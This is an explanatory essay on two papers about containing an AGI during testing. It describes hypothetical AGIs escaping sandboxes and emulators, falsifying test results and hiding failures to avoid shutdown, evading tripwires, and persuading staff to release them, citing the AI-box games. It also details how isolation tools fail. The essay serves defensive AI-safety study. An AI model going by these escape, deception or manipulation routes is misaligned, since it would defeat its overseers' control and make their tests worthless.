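# "The AGI Containment Problem" and "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy

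## What are the two papers, and why did their authors think that testing an AGI could be dangerous?

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2019), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, discuss how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without the test causing harm. An AGI is an AI that performs at a human-comparable level on most cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program, which performs well at only one. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI might interfere with its developers' tests, so the developers should build the test environment as a security system and treat the AGI as a possible intruder. Neither paper reports an experiment, and both base their case on reasoning about incentives and on the record of flaws in ordinary software.

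"The AGI Containment Problem" appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 2 April 2016. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy revised it twice before the AGI-16 conference, held in New York on 16–19 July, and Springer published it in the proceedings. Babcock also spoke on the subject that year at a colloquium of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" followed in July 2017. Cambridge University Press published it in October 2019 as chapter 8 of *Next-Generation Ethics*, a collection edited by Ali E. Abbas.

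In both papers the authors thank Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures for funding. Tallinn co-founded Skype and later the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy describes him as a major MIRI donor. In the guidelines Yampolskiy also thanks the institute and Elon Musk, who backed the grants programme announced in its *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015). So the money came from people who already took the danger seriously. This is worth knowing because the papers contain no data, but no step of the argument depends on it.

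Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy use "containment" to mean keeping an AI under test from acting outside its test environment or falsifying what the testers observe. Other writers call this boxing or confinement. The container is the software and hardware that enforces it, and a vulnerability is a software or hardware flaw that lets a program do something it isn't permitted to do. Containment fails if the AI escapes, but also if it falsifies a result, because the developers may then release the system based on evidence that the system itself has shaped.

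### What earlier work had left out

Earlier work on confinement mostly concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for confining such a system more securely while still letting humanity benefit from it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* dealt with a confined AI that can only answer questions, and conceded that even this is not particularly safe, because the people who read the answers are still vulnerable to traps and manipulation.

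Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought that this starting point pushed the whole field toward measures that no working laboratory would adopt. If the AI is superintelligent, researchers have to assume that it can carry out any attack that seems possible in theory, and they can accept only a container that they have strong theoretical grounds to call unbreakable. In practice that means letting the AI answer only a handful of yes/no questions, or running all of its computations in encrypted form, which takes an enormous amount of computing power. A team that worked this way would fall behind its competitors. Yampolskiy had proposed the yes/no protocol himself, so the criticism applied to his own work too. The literature lacked a container for the kind of system that a laboratory might one day run, perhaps only as intelligent as a person or less so, with motives that nobody has checked.

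"The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) argues that an off switch works on present software because that software has no concept of the switch. An AGI that understands its situation could find ways around it, and containment is the work of blocking them. This answers a more relaxed view, that there is no need to worry because cutting the power stops software. An article summarized on the Guardian's topic page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* in August 2014 expressed a similar view, saying that people should be cautious but can maintain control.

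### The Super Mario scenario

*The AGI Containment Problem* uses the example of an agent that plays the video game Super Mario Bros. to show how an ordinary test could go wrong. The researchers reward the agent only for its score. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates an old game console on a modern computer. The researchers are thinking only about the game, not about the emulator or the computer it runs on.

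At first the agent learns that coins and enemies give points. But old games contain bugs, and some of the bugs give points too. A human player can tell a bug from a rule because he has some idea of what the programmers meant, while the agent has only the score to go by. If Mario can pass through a certain wall under odd conditions, that is as much a fact about the agent's world as the height of a jump. If passing through the wall raises the score, training will strengthen the habit.

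Suppose that one of these bugs gives the agent control over the part of memory that holds the score. The agent no longer needs to collect coins, since it can write in the largest number that fits. In four bytes, with one bit used for the sign, that number is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. But no score counts as enough under this reward, so a larger number would be better. The game has no room to store one, so the agent gains by getting out of the game and into the emulator, which determines how the game's memory works. The emulator has limits too, so the agent gains by getting out of it as well, into the computer around it, which has more memory in which to write more digits.

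The agent doesn't need to be hostile to the researchers at any point in this chain, because each step outward is worth taking for the same reason as collecting the first coin. Yampolskiy (2014) had collected everyday examples of the same behavior. Counterfeiters make money directly, without providing the goods and services that money is supposed to reward, and some students bribe teachers or break into school computers to change their grades. Everyone involved in those cases knows what the money or the grade is for, whereas the Mario agent has no such knowledge about its reward.

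Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, read the scenario as a claim that the first AGI could develop from a narrow game-playing program, and they mention doubts about that route. The point about incentives holds whatever the AGI developed from.

### What an AGI under test might pursue

One could reply that the researchers simply chose a silly goal. The authors' answer draws on the theory of AI drives, which Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008. Very different final goals can lead a capable agent to the same intermediate goals, because things like continued existence and more computing power help with almost anything. The abstract of *The AGI Containment Problem* and the slides of Babcock's talk, MIRI's *The AGI Containment Problem*, between them name five such subgoals for an AGI under test:

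- To make it more likely that similar AGIs exist, for instance by copying itself onto the internet. A future with more agents working toward a goal is likely to contain more of what the goal asks for.
- To take control of the environment in which it runs. That environment decides how long the program runs, what it can reach and when it stops.
- To gain access to resources outside, such as other computers.
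- To score well on its tests, whether or not it has the quality that the tests are supposed to measure.
- To convince developers and operators to do dangerous things.

Babcock adds in his slides that finding security vulnerabilities could help with all of the first four. He therefore treats the problem as a branch of computer security, because whatever the AGI is after, it would use familiar types of flaws that engineers can look for in advance. Persuasion is the exception, since it works on people and needs no software flaw.

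Of the items on the list, good test scores do the most damage to the tests, though they look the most innocent. Developers use test results to decide whether to release a system, alter it or shut it down, so a system with goals beyond the test has an incentive to score well even if the task itself is irrelevant to those goals. MIRI described the same worry as a theme of the colloquium where Babcock spoke, writing in *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* that systems that can reason about means and ends may have incentives to conceal failures that would get them shut down. Babcock's abstract, in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on robustness and error-tolerance* (2016), likewise warns that a misbehaving AGI might modify its test results. A safety test could therefore give the same score to a system that is safe and to one that passes in order to be released.

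The authors see a circular problem here. Prudent developers would want to know whether an AGI is dangerous before running it, but they would have to run it to test it. A dangerous AGI could use the test as an opportunity to act, and might also make the results unreliable. The authors therefore propose a container in which developers can run tests safely and reliably even when they do not know the AGI's motives or abilities.

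Developers can partly avoid this circular problem, because an AGI would rarely appear fully developed. They can first test a small version that is too weak to do damage, then apply what they learn to the next, stronger version. This works only if ability grows in steps that developers notice and the weak version behaves like the strong one, and neither is certain. Because developers might not notice a breakthrough before a system escapes, "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" recommends cheap containment even for groups that have no AGI.

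### How much the argument assumes

The argument depends on a system that understands that it is a program running on a computer, and that the people watching will act on what they see. An agent can find bugs inside Mario without understanding any of this. If it tries enough combinations of buttons, it will stumble on some bugs, and training will keep the ones that raise its score. The same blind search is much less likely to get it out of the emulator, because almost every sequence of button presses leaves the emulator itself unchanged, and the score doesn't show whether one failed attempt came closer than another. So the scenario includes an unstated switch from an agent that exploits the game, which can be quite stupid, to one that gets out of the emulator, which must have some idea of what lies beyond it.

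It also needs goals that extend beyond the test. If the Mario agent values only the number in one piece of memory, a copy of itself on a distant computer adds nothing to that number, except perhaps by guarding against people who might reset it. An agent that aims only to reach the end of the level on the screen has even less reason to leave. Rewarding a system during training also doesn't guarantee that the trained system pursues the reward, since it may have learned some other habit that happened to earn points. How many of the five subgoals appear, and how strongly, depends on what the system ends up pursuing, which the developers may not know. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expect these subgoals from many motivational systems, but say that certainly not all would produce them.

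The danger also depends on which skills an AGI has. The guidelines give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, which was superhuman at chess but worse than a person at tic-tac-toe. The authors use a list of human "cognitive superpowers" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to identify which abilities would be dangerous in a test. An AGI good at strategy and hacking might plan an escape through security vulnerabilities, while one good at social manipulation might try to manipulate the staff. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at both of these poses a different and probably smaller problem.

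The authors say that even if the theory of AI drives is false, it would still be useful as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. A container that holds a system with all of these subgoals will also hold a system with none of them. This is reasonable, and engineers likewise build bridges for heavier loads than they expect. But building for an upper bound can be very expensive, which was the authors' own complaint about people who planned for a superintelligence. They try to avoid this problem by always assuming bad motives but varying the assumed ability, so that a weaker system calls for a cheaper container. Whether that works depends on judging the system's ability correctly beforehand, which would be harder if the system had reason to hide it.

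### Why start in 2016, and what containment is for

Since no AGI existed, the authors had to explain why anyone should work on containing one. Their main reason is lead time. Some of the technical problems would take years to solve, and a laboratory that has just made a breakthrough will not wait for the answers. Researchers will also treat a secure container as a burden if it does not run with the tools they prefer, so somebody has to find and remove such conflicts before the container is urgently needed. Babcock's slides put it in terms of ordinary security practice, where one fixes vulnerabilities in the short term and the architecture in the long term. An architecture is very hard to change once a whole field has built its software on it, while a vulnerability may take only an afternoon to repair.

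Nobody in 2016 knew how an AGI would work internally, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy accepted that this limited part of the work on containment. They did not think it was feasible yet to design checks on the content of an AGI's plans, because most of the algorithms behind those plans did not exist. But developers could start immediately on restricting what a program can reach or where its code can run, because these restrictions do not depend on the algorithm in the same way.

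Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy call containment a tool for developing safer AGI designs, not a long-term solution. "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" mentions value learning, the attempt to build an AI that learns what people want, as another key project for AGI safety. Such a design would need a great deal of testing before anyone relied on it. Yampolskiy made a similarly modest claim in 2011, when he wrote of a protocol that might delay the harm. On this view, a container succeeds if it holds until the tests are finished and the developers can trust the results.

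## What must a container do, and how are its layers meant to protect one another?

A container can block departures from normal operation only if somebody has defined normal operation. *The AGI Containment Problem* borrows its definition from programming: developers should be able to read everything an AGI does as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function takes inputs, returns an output and does nothing else. It doesn't look at the clock, write to a disk or leave anything behind for the next call. A deterministic function always returns the same output for the same inputs. In symbols, which are not the authors' own, a single step of the AGI would be

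(output, new state) = f(input, old state, random seed)

and nothing would enter or leave the computation except the items in brackets.

Real computers constantly depart from this model. Timings vary from run to run, chips give off radio waves, and deleted files stay on a disk until new data overwrites them. Programmers can usually ignore this because ordinary programs make no use of it. An AGI that wanted to influence its tests or reach the outside world would have reason to look for these side effects, so Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turn the model into six requirements. They add that the container should stay secure even if the AGI proves much more intelligent than its developers expected.

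### The six requirements

Developers need to know everything their system interacts with, so the container must prevent unintended input and output channels. The most obvious is the internet, but an AGI might also communicate by radio interference, read the remains of deleted files, or store information in one test and retrieve it in the next. The radio channel has a precedent in *GSMem* (2015), cited in the slides of Babcock's talk, also titled *The AGI Containment Problem*. In that work, Guri and colleagues used a mobile phone to receive data from a computer with no network connection.

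The container must also keep log files and debugging information out of the AGI's control. A programmer who uses a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, should see the computation that actually took place, not false information supplied by the AGI. Otherwise, testers could find nothing wrong in the records and draw a false conclusion. Common debuggers are vulnerable to this kind of tampering because they were not designed for programs that might be hostile.

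Reliable checks prevent a breach from going unnoticed. They include tripwires, which shut the AGI down when it does something that should not happen. The AGI must not be able to remove these checks. Even if it can inspect the rest of itself, it must not be able to study them in detail, because it could then plan around them.

Reproducibility lets researchers investigate a suspicious event by adding measuring instruments and running the AGI again on the same inputs, expecting the same behavior. If they can't reproduce the event, they can't tell whether it was a bug or deliberate. All randomness must therefore come from a recorded seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, and not from race conditions, where the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Large parallel computations often violate this requirement because they round numbers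 slightly differently on each run. But if the AGI's behavior depends only on its inputs and the seed, it can't behave differently because someone is measuring it, as the instruments are not among its inputs.

After a test, developers must be able to return the hardware to a pristine state. The AGI should never be able to rewrite firmware, the software inside devices such as disks, because firmware survives when people erase everything else. Babcock's slides list malware that has persisted in graphics cards, USB devices and disk controllers. Without a secure reset, one AGI could tamper with the tests of every later AGI on the same machine.

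The last requirement is test isolation, which means that experiments run at the same time or on the same hardware must not exchange information. If researchers test five copies of a system and the copies can communicate, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than five. Timing is a familiar weakness, because a program with access to a clock can learn a lot about the programs running alongside it.

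The slides list one more condition before these six, that the computer runs only the code the developers want, where they want it. An AGI could break this condition without outside help. If one of its components has a memory error and another passes data to it, the AGI could, according to the slides, "execute code by thinking certain thoughts".

The function model constrains how the AGI produces an output and where the output goes, but not whether the output is true. A system that behaves well in a test to gain its release breaks none of the six requirements. Developers would have an accurate record of what it did, but would still have to judge whether it would behave the same way once released.

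### The mechanisms and their limits

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, so Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turned to tools that engineers already used to run untrusted programs.

The most basic protection is the programming language. In principle, a program that contains no call to a network function can't open a network connection, even if an AGI would find one useful. But this holds only if the language prevents memory errors, and languages such as C++ don't. Rust and Haskell are safer, but programs written in them usually call libraries written in less safe languages, and the machine-learning packages popular in 2017 were partly written in C. Even a program with no unsafe parts depends on the hardware, and researchers have shown that certain computations can cause errors in memory chips.

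An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, removes the most dangerous channel. It doesn't protect the logs, the tripwires or the hardware, because the AGI is on the same side of the gap. Developers who run into a technical problem may also set up an unofficial connection to get around it. Babcock didn't expect laboratories to accept an air gap. In his slides, he predicts that developers will run all AGI experiments on networked computers, and that the likely compromise is a router that limits where messages can come from and go.

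A sandbox is an operating-system feature or tool that restricts which files, devices and connections a program may use. In the simplest version, the program gives up most of its rights before it does anything risky and cannot get them back. The operating system must enforce these restrictions correctly, and a flaw in its kernel, or core, can cancel them.

A virtual machine separates a program from the real computer by running it on a simulated one with its own operating system. It can restrict network traffic, separate processes that share hardware and keep the AGI away from firmware, so it covers more of the requirements than a sandbox does. Its weak point is the software that runs the simulation. Researchers repeatedly found flaws in this software that let a program cross from the simulated computer to the real one.

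*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* adds instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates the processor one instruction at a time. Malware analysts use it to watch suspicious programs closely. Emulation makes programs run much more slowly, which hurts AI more than most software. An emulator also has bugs of its own, as did the emulator that the Super Mario agent got out of.

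AI developers also depend on hardware that these tools handle badly. Graphics processors, which do much of the computation in machine learning, have complex firmware and share memory with the host computer, but lack the protections of an ordinary processor. Their driver needs low-level access to the hardware. Babcock's slides quote a former Nvidia driver developer who estimated that one part of the driver has one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. A virtual machine that lets the AGI use a graphics processor therefore exposes a large and fragile piece of software. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy weren't sure how best to deal with this, but suggested checking and limiting the commands that reach the driver, or modifying an open-source driver.

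Large AI systems also run on clusters of many computers. Each machine would need a trusted program with high privileges to enforce the rules, alongside an AGI process with very few privileges. The machines have to exchange data constantly, so developers can't simply close the connections between them. Existing sandboxes had not been designed for this arrangement, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected most of them to be unsuitable or need careful adaptation.

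### Do the tools still have flaws?

In 2017 Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy searched a public database of software vulnerabilities. They reported that people had discovered critical vulnerabilities within the past two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing tool they looked at. They didn't list the tools or give a count, so nobody can repeat the search exactly.

In the preprint *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) made a more careful comparison over a period of the same length. They examined five products that run code from AI agents, and the engine, or isolation software, inside each. Between May 2024 and May 2026, researchers and developers published 11 vulnerabilities in four of the five engines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class seven of these, found in three of the engines, as escapes or possible escapes to the host computer. The fifth engine had no published vulnerabilities,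 but they call it unmeasured rather than safe because they found no academic study of it and no public program of automated bug-hunting for it.

So the general claim of 2017 still holds, since people regularly find flaws in well-known isolation tools. The stronger claim, that every tool had critical flaws, does not apply to all five engines. The number of published flaws also depends partly on how hard people have looked for them.

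Andronchik and Lokhmakov judged each product on how well it resists escape, how much it reveals about the host, whether its operator can add further protections, and how quickly it receives security fixes. No product did fully well on all four. Engine developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but two of the products had kept the same engine version for more than a year, so a laboratory can choose a good engine and still run it with known flaws.

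The comparison covers only part of what the 2016 paper asked for. For example, it excludes leaks through timing, so it can't show whether parallel tests are isolated from one another. Current sandboxes may also lack trustworthy records. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that none of four current agent sandboxes, as shipped, produces a record of its access decisions that an outsider can verify. *Tracekit Box* presents its own product as an alternative, so independent confirmation would be useful.

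### Layers and tripwires

Since each mechanism will probably have flaws, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy want several with overlapping protections, so that containment does not fail when one of them does. Security engineers call this defense in depth. For example, one might run the AGI under the rules of a safe language, inside a sandbox, inside a virtual machine, on a restricted network. The AGI can reach flaws in an outer layer only after breaking through the layers inside it, so a flaw in the virtual machine software does no harm as long as the sandbox contains the AGI.

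The layers also give developers time to respond. If an AGI breaks out of the sandbox, it is still inside the virtual machine, and a detector further out can report the breach before the AGI escapes that too. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy would ideally put detectors in the outer layers, because a detector inside the sandbox is easier for the AGI to find and may fail along with it. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes one such detector, which would inspect a virtual machine for any running code that isn't on an approved list.

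An AGI's outputs can bypass these layers, because developers often view them on their own computers, outside the container. "The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) identifies two routes by which an AGI could use its outputs to gain high-level control without escaping from the virtual machine. Software that displays images has had memory errors, and the terminal windows in which programmers read text have also had flaws. The paper considers these routes more critical to defend than the others because they leave fewer layers between the AGI and the outside.

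*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* distinguishes semantic from technical tripwires. A semantic tripwire checks the content of the AGI's thoughts or plans, such as whether it is planning to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire checks only how the program runs, such as whether it has modified itself, whether its data structures are intact, or whether code is executing where none should be. Only technical tripwires seemed feasible at the time. The paper also suggests studying honeypots, which here would be fake escape routes with an alarm attached.

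A technical tripwire can catch an AGI that breaks something, but not one that only gives a deceptive answer, because exactly the same code may produce both deceptive and honest answers. To catch deception, developers would need a well-hidden semantic tripwire. An AGI that could read its own memory might otherwise find the check and learn which thoughts set it off. Developers may also switch off any tripwire that raises too many false alarms.

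### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the papers. Suppose that a container has three layers and that each fails in 1 attack out of 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 of attacks, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that in 2% of attacks a single shared flaw opens all three layers at once, and that in the other 98% they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is

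0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 1 in 48. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared flaw.

Now suppose each breach has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm in time for the developers to stop the AGI. If the layers are independent, the AGI has to get past three alarms, so the risk falls by a factor of eight, to 1 in 8,000. If the layers share a flaw, one breach opens all three, and the developers have only one chance to notice. With a 2% chance of a shared flaw, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.125, or about 1 in 99.

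"Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" advises developers to combine mechanisms from as many categories as feasible, because those in the same category tend to have similar strengths and limitations.

| Container | All layers fail | All layers fail and no alarm stops the AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three layers with a shared flaw | about 1 in 48 | about 1 in 99 |
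| Four layers with the same shared flaw | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 100 |
| Three layers, of which only two share the flaw | about 1 in 336 | about 1 in 1,600 |

Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw adds almost no protection, while replacing one of the three with a dissimilar layer cuts the risk by a factor of seven, even without alarms. The replacement is worthwhile as long as the new layer fails less than about 7 times in 10. The advice is therefore sound and, if anything, could be stronger.

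The calculation treats each attack as a single attempt, which overstates the container's security. An AGI that can retry and keep its progress needs on average ten attempts per layer, or thirty in all, rather than a thousand. Partly for this reason, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy want intrusion detection, which penalizes failed attempts and stops the AGI from building on its progress.

Nobody has measured the 2% for a real container, but shared weaknesses do exist. The software industry also uses the word "container" for a package of programs that runs on the host computer's own kernel. *Tracekit Box* points out that a kernel bug affecting one of these containers affects all of them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count about 3,500 published kernel vulnerabilities in the period in which the five engines had 11, though an attacker inside a sandbox could not reach all of the kernel vulnerabilities.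 *SideKernel* (2026) therefore argues for small virtual machines, which each have their own reduced kernel, and notes that many cloud providers use them for untrusted code.

The comparison of sandboxes includes an even closer parallel to the example, a product in which a single setting rules out four protective layers. This is a configuration choice, not a software bug, but an operator who counted those layers as independent would badly overestimate the product's security.

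### Gaps between the layers

Pittman and colleagues objected in 2018 that protections can also fail when they are not integrated with one another, a problem they call "stovepiping". In their view, stovepiping concentrates risk, keeps information from passing between the protections and leaves isolated zones of vulnerability. An AGI changes as it gains experience, so it might disrupt such an arrangement, deliberately or even by accident, and escape.

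They give no example of such a gap in an actual container, and they don't describe an integrated container. A gap could arise if the people who configure the sandbox assume that the virtual machine restricts network traffic, while the people who configure the virtual machine assume that the sandbox does, so that nothing restricts it.

The detection layer answers part of this criticism. Detectors in the outer layers report on what has happened further in, and an alarm in one place can lead developers to shut down the whole system. But detectors work by recognizing broken rules, and there may be no rule that covers a gap. The function model is a better answer in principle, because it forbids every channel that the developers have not listed. However, no single mechanism enforces the whole model, so somebody still has to check that the separate mechanisms together cover it.

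Fully integrating the layers would bring back the problem of the shared flaw, because one mistake in a program that controlled every layer could open the entire container. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the layers share alarms but not code or privileges. The sandbox could then stop the virtual machine by raising an alarm, but a fault in the sandbox could not switch off the virtual machine's own protections.

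## How much containment should a developer pay for, and what can people undo?

Each extra layer of containment makes an AI harder to develop, because it may slow the AI down, take days to set up, or break a tool developers rely on. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy therefore describe three levels, and expect developers to accept a more burdensome one only when they believe their system needs it. The table gives the examples from *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*.

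| Level | Whom it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Developers who don't think they have an AGI and will use only what is simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes |
| Medium | Developers who know their system may be about as capable as a person | Stopping the AI from gathering information about its researchers between runs; outside supervision in real time, tested with drills; instruction-level virtualization; specialized hardware |
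| Heavy | Developers who may have a superintelligence | A few yes/no answers, shuffled before output; encrypted computation; a data center in a very inaccessible place |

Medium containment has to keep costs within the same order of magnitude. A training run that used to take ten days might take thirty, but not three hundred.

The meaning of "heavy" containment changed between the two papers. The 2016 paper sorts mechanisms by the burden they place on developers, and its heavy mechanisms are the most burdensome. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* still defines light and medium containment by that burden, but it defines heavy containment as the kind that developers have strong theoretical reason to think nothing can get around. The change had begun by 2 June 2016, the date MIRI gives for Babcock's talk. His slides, *The AGI Containment Problem*, reserve heavy containment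 for cases where only "a provable guarantee of security will do".

Cost and certainty usually go together, but not always. A remote data center is expensive but provides no proof that the AI can't get out, while a cheap mechanism with such a proof would be light by the old definition and heavy by the new one. Medium containment has a similar problem. The guidelines list instruction-level virtualization there, but elsewhere they describe instruction-level emulation, which seems to be much the same technique, as having a heavy computational overhead.

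The guidelines also have each level include all the layers of the one below it, which would let a laboratory start cheaply and add to what it has. But not all of the examples combine easily. Encrypted computation makes the AI's intermediate steps unreadable without the key, so a supervisor at the medium level would need the key to keep following them.

### Why a cheap container might protect more

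The argument for cheaper levels of containment is that teams afraid of falling behind competitors may refuse to use an expensive container, and then it protects nobody. For example, suppose a light container stops half of all escape attempts and 90% of laboratories use it, while a heavy one stops 99% but only 5% use it. If attempts are spread evenly across laboratories, light containment stops 45% of them and heavy containment about 5%. At these rates of use, light containment stops more attempts overall as long as it stops more than about 1 in 18 at the laboratories that use it.

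A superintelligence might push it below that figure, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy say light containment is unlikely to be enough for one. The calculation also treats every escape as equally bad, though one escape by a very capable system could do more harm than a hundred by weak ones. So the argument works well for the many laboratories with weak systems, but much less well for whichever laboratory is furthest ahead. They call the older focus on heavy containment sensible, because people easily misjudge both the risk and the difficulty.

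A mechanism can also move to a less burdensome level. If it runs fast but doesn't work with the tools researchers prefer, the guidelines classify it as a medium burden until somebody fixes the conflict. Ordinary engineering can therefore improve containment at both cautious and careless laboratories without asking anyone to accept a greater burden.

### A small laboratory at each level

Five researchers who are training an agent to play old video games, and who don't think they are anywhere near an AGI, might use the light level of containment. They would run the game and the agent in a virtual machine, block the network connections they don't need, and keep files about themselves out of the training data. Training would take about as long as before. Babcock's slides propose making this even easier by automating the setup and hardening common tools such as OpenAI Gym, a collection of test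 environments.

Then the agent starts doing well at games it has never seen, and the researchers wonder what else it can do. At the medium level, they erase its stored data between runs so it can't build up a picture of who they are. A colleague outside the container watches each run and can stop it, and the researchers sometimes stage an incident to check that he stops the run. They also make sure the games contain few clues about the outside world, a condition that DeepMind's Atari-playing program arguably already met, according to the guidelines. Runs take three times as long, but the researchers can still change the agent's design and watch it play.

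At the heavy level of containment, the researchers can no longer watch the agent. Five yes/no answers allow only 2^5 = 32 different outputs, which is too few for a persuasive message but also too few for a recording of a game or a useful error report. The researchers can ask whether the agent finished a level of the game but can't see how. Even a one-bit answer can be false, and if they ask whether the agent is safe to release, a false "yes" could do as much harm as any persuasive message.

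### Choosing before anyone knows

The scheme's main difficulty is that researchers have to choose each level of containment before they know what the agent can do. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy require a container to hold even an unexpectedly intelligent AI, and they warn about surprise breakthroughs. Together, the requirement and the warning seem to call for heavy containment from the first day, which the authors say developers won't accept.

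Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy reply that light containment only has to hold until developers notice they have made a breakthrough. The developers can then move up a level of containment.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon the developers notice the AGI's new abilities. Suppose a new AGI has a 1% chance per day of escaping from a light container. If the developers notice after 10 days, the chance that it has already escaped is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If they notice after 100 days, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Testing regularly for new abilities could therefore reduce the risk as much as a better sandbox.

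The reply works best in what the guidelines call a soft takeoff, where ability grows gradually and developers can learn about it by experiment. In a hard takeoff, ability rises very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps because the AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The daily chance of escape would then not stay at 1%, and developers might have only hours to notice. Experts disagreed about which to expect. An AGI might also hide what it can do, and developers might be slow to recognize a breakthrough that would require them to pay for a better container.

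Even a laboratory that notices in time can't move up a level immediately, because it has to buy hardware and train a supervisor. It would have to prepare these beforehand or stop running the system until they were ready.

"Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" leaves the choice of level to later work. It proposes estimating upper and lower bounds on how well an AGI of a given intelligence could find particular types of flaws, and using those bounds to tell developers which level they are likely to need. Without such estimates, developers know which three levels they can buy but not which one they need. Since an underestimate can't always be corrected afterward, they should probably choose a level for the most capable system they could plausibly have, not for the one they expect.

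### What the 2017 guidelines add

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* divides the work into seven subproblems: threat modeling, the tradeoff between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation (keeping the container secure when one of its parts fails). The authors wanted to avoid blind spots, and found that the subproblems affect one another in unexpected ways. For example, a tripwire may have to limit what its alarm reveals. If the alarm shows the staff exactly what the AGI did, the AGI can send them a message through its choice of actions.

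The threat model sorts attacks by the ability they require. Bostrom's list of abilities includes hacking, strategy, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and "intelligence amplification", which covers skill at programming AI. An AGI that is good at technology might find surprising side channels, and one with other strengths might make the staff a tempting offer or a serious threat. Sorting attacks this way helps a laboratory choose a containment level, because it can test for hacking ability without measuring overall intelligence. Self-improvement needs particular attention because it could make recent test results out of date.

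The authors also set three criteria for judging a container:

- Soundness means that people will be able to trust the container eventually, after independent experts have reviewed it. A few simple bugs are acceptable, but a design that would still be insecure after the repairs is not.
- Breadth means that the container covers all reasonable scenarios, because an AGI might come from a company or a university, from a team of any size, and from unknown algorithms.
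- Usability means that researchers can work inside the container. The authors worry most about a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something important to get around a limit.

Over time, soundness and usability conflict. Independent review takes years, but researchers change their tools often, and each change may require new, unreviewed code. The authors' best suggestion, besides starting early, is to build on existing tools, whose past flaws people can at least look up.

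### Hiding information from an AI that has to learn values

A container can also limit what the AI knows. Details about the researchers, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware around it would help it devise attacks. "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" defends this reliance on secrecy because researchers control everything the contained AGI learns from. Security engineers usually distrust protection that depends on secrecy because outsiders find things out.

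At the light level, developers leave such material out, perhaps using a content filter. Medium containment uses a virtual environment with few clues. Heavy containment would put all of the AGI's computations inside a virtual world, with a proof that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. The authors doubt that anyone can provide such a proof. It is also unclear how much an AGI could work out from a little data. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a very small amount might be enough for a superintelligence, while Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation.

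Hiding information about people from a system conflicts with teaching it their values. To learn what people value, a system has to learn what they fear losing and whom they pity, and it could use the same knowledge to choose a threat or plead for its release. The authors hope that some subset of this information is enough to teach values but not enough for manipulation, though they give no example. They expect that value learning will make hiding information less effective and that developers will therefore need other protections against manipulation.

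They seem to be right. Today's large language models learn from huge collections of human writing, which contain plenty about psychology and computer security, so their developers gave up most of this protection at the start. Developers can still hide particular facts, such as who is on duty and where the tripwires are.

### What people can undo

An AI can escape without a software flaw if somebody opens the container for it. The evidence that an AI could talk a person into this comes from the AI-box experiment, a role-play that Yudkowsky first ran in 2002. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who was sure he would never release the AI. They typed to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered to pay $10 if the gatekeeper held out, and $20 in a second game with another volunteer. Both gatekeepers let him out. He says he later played three more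 games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

A pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, repeated the exercise in 2013. He reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He then played the AI in two more games to find out whether he had won by skill or luck, and lost both. He thinks the gatekeeper should win by default.

This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal", and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The rules he wrote after the second game also let one gatekeeper decide alone whether to release the AI and forbid him to consult friends, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree. But a human played the AI, and a superintelligence should do at least as well. The games show that persuasion sometimes works on a confident person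 with little at stake, but they don't show how often it would work on trained staff.

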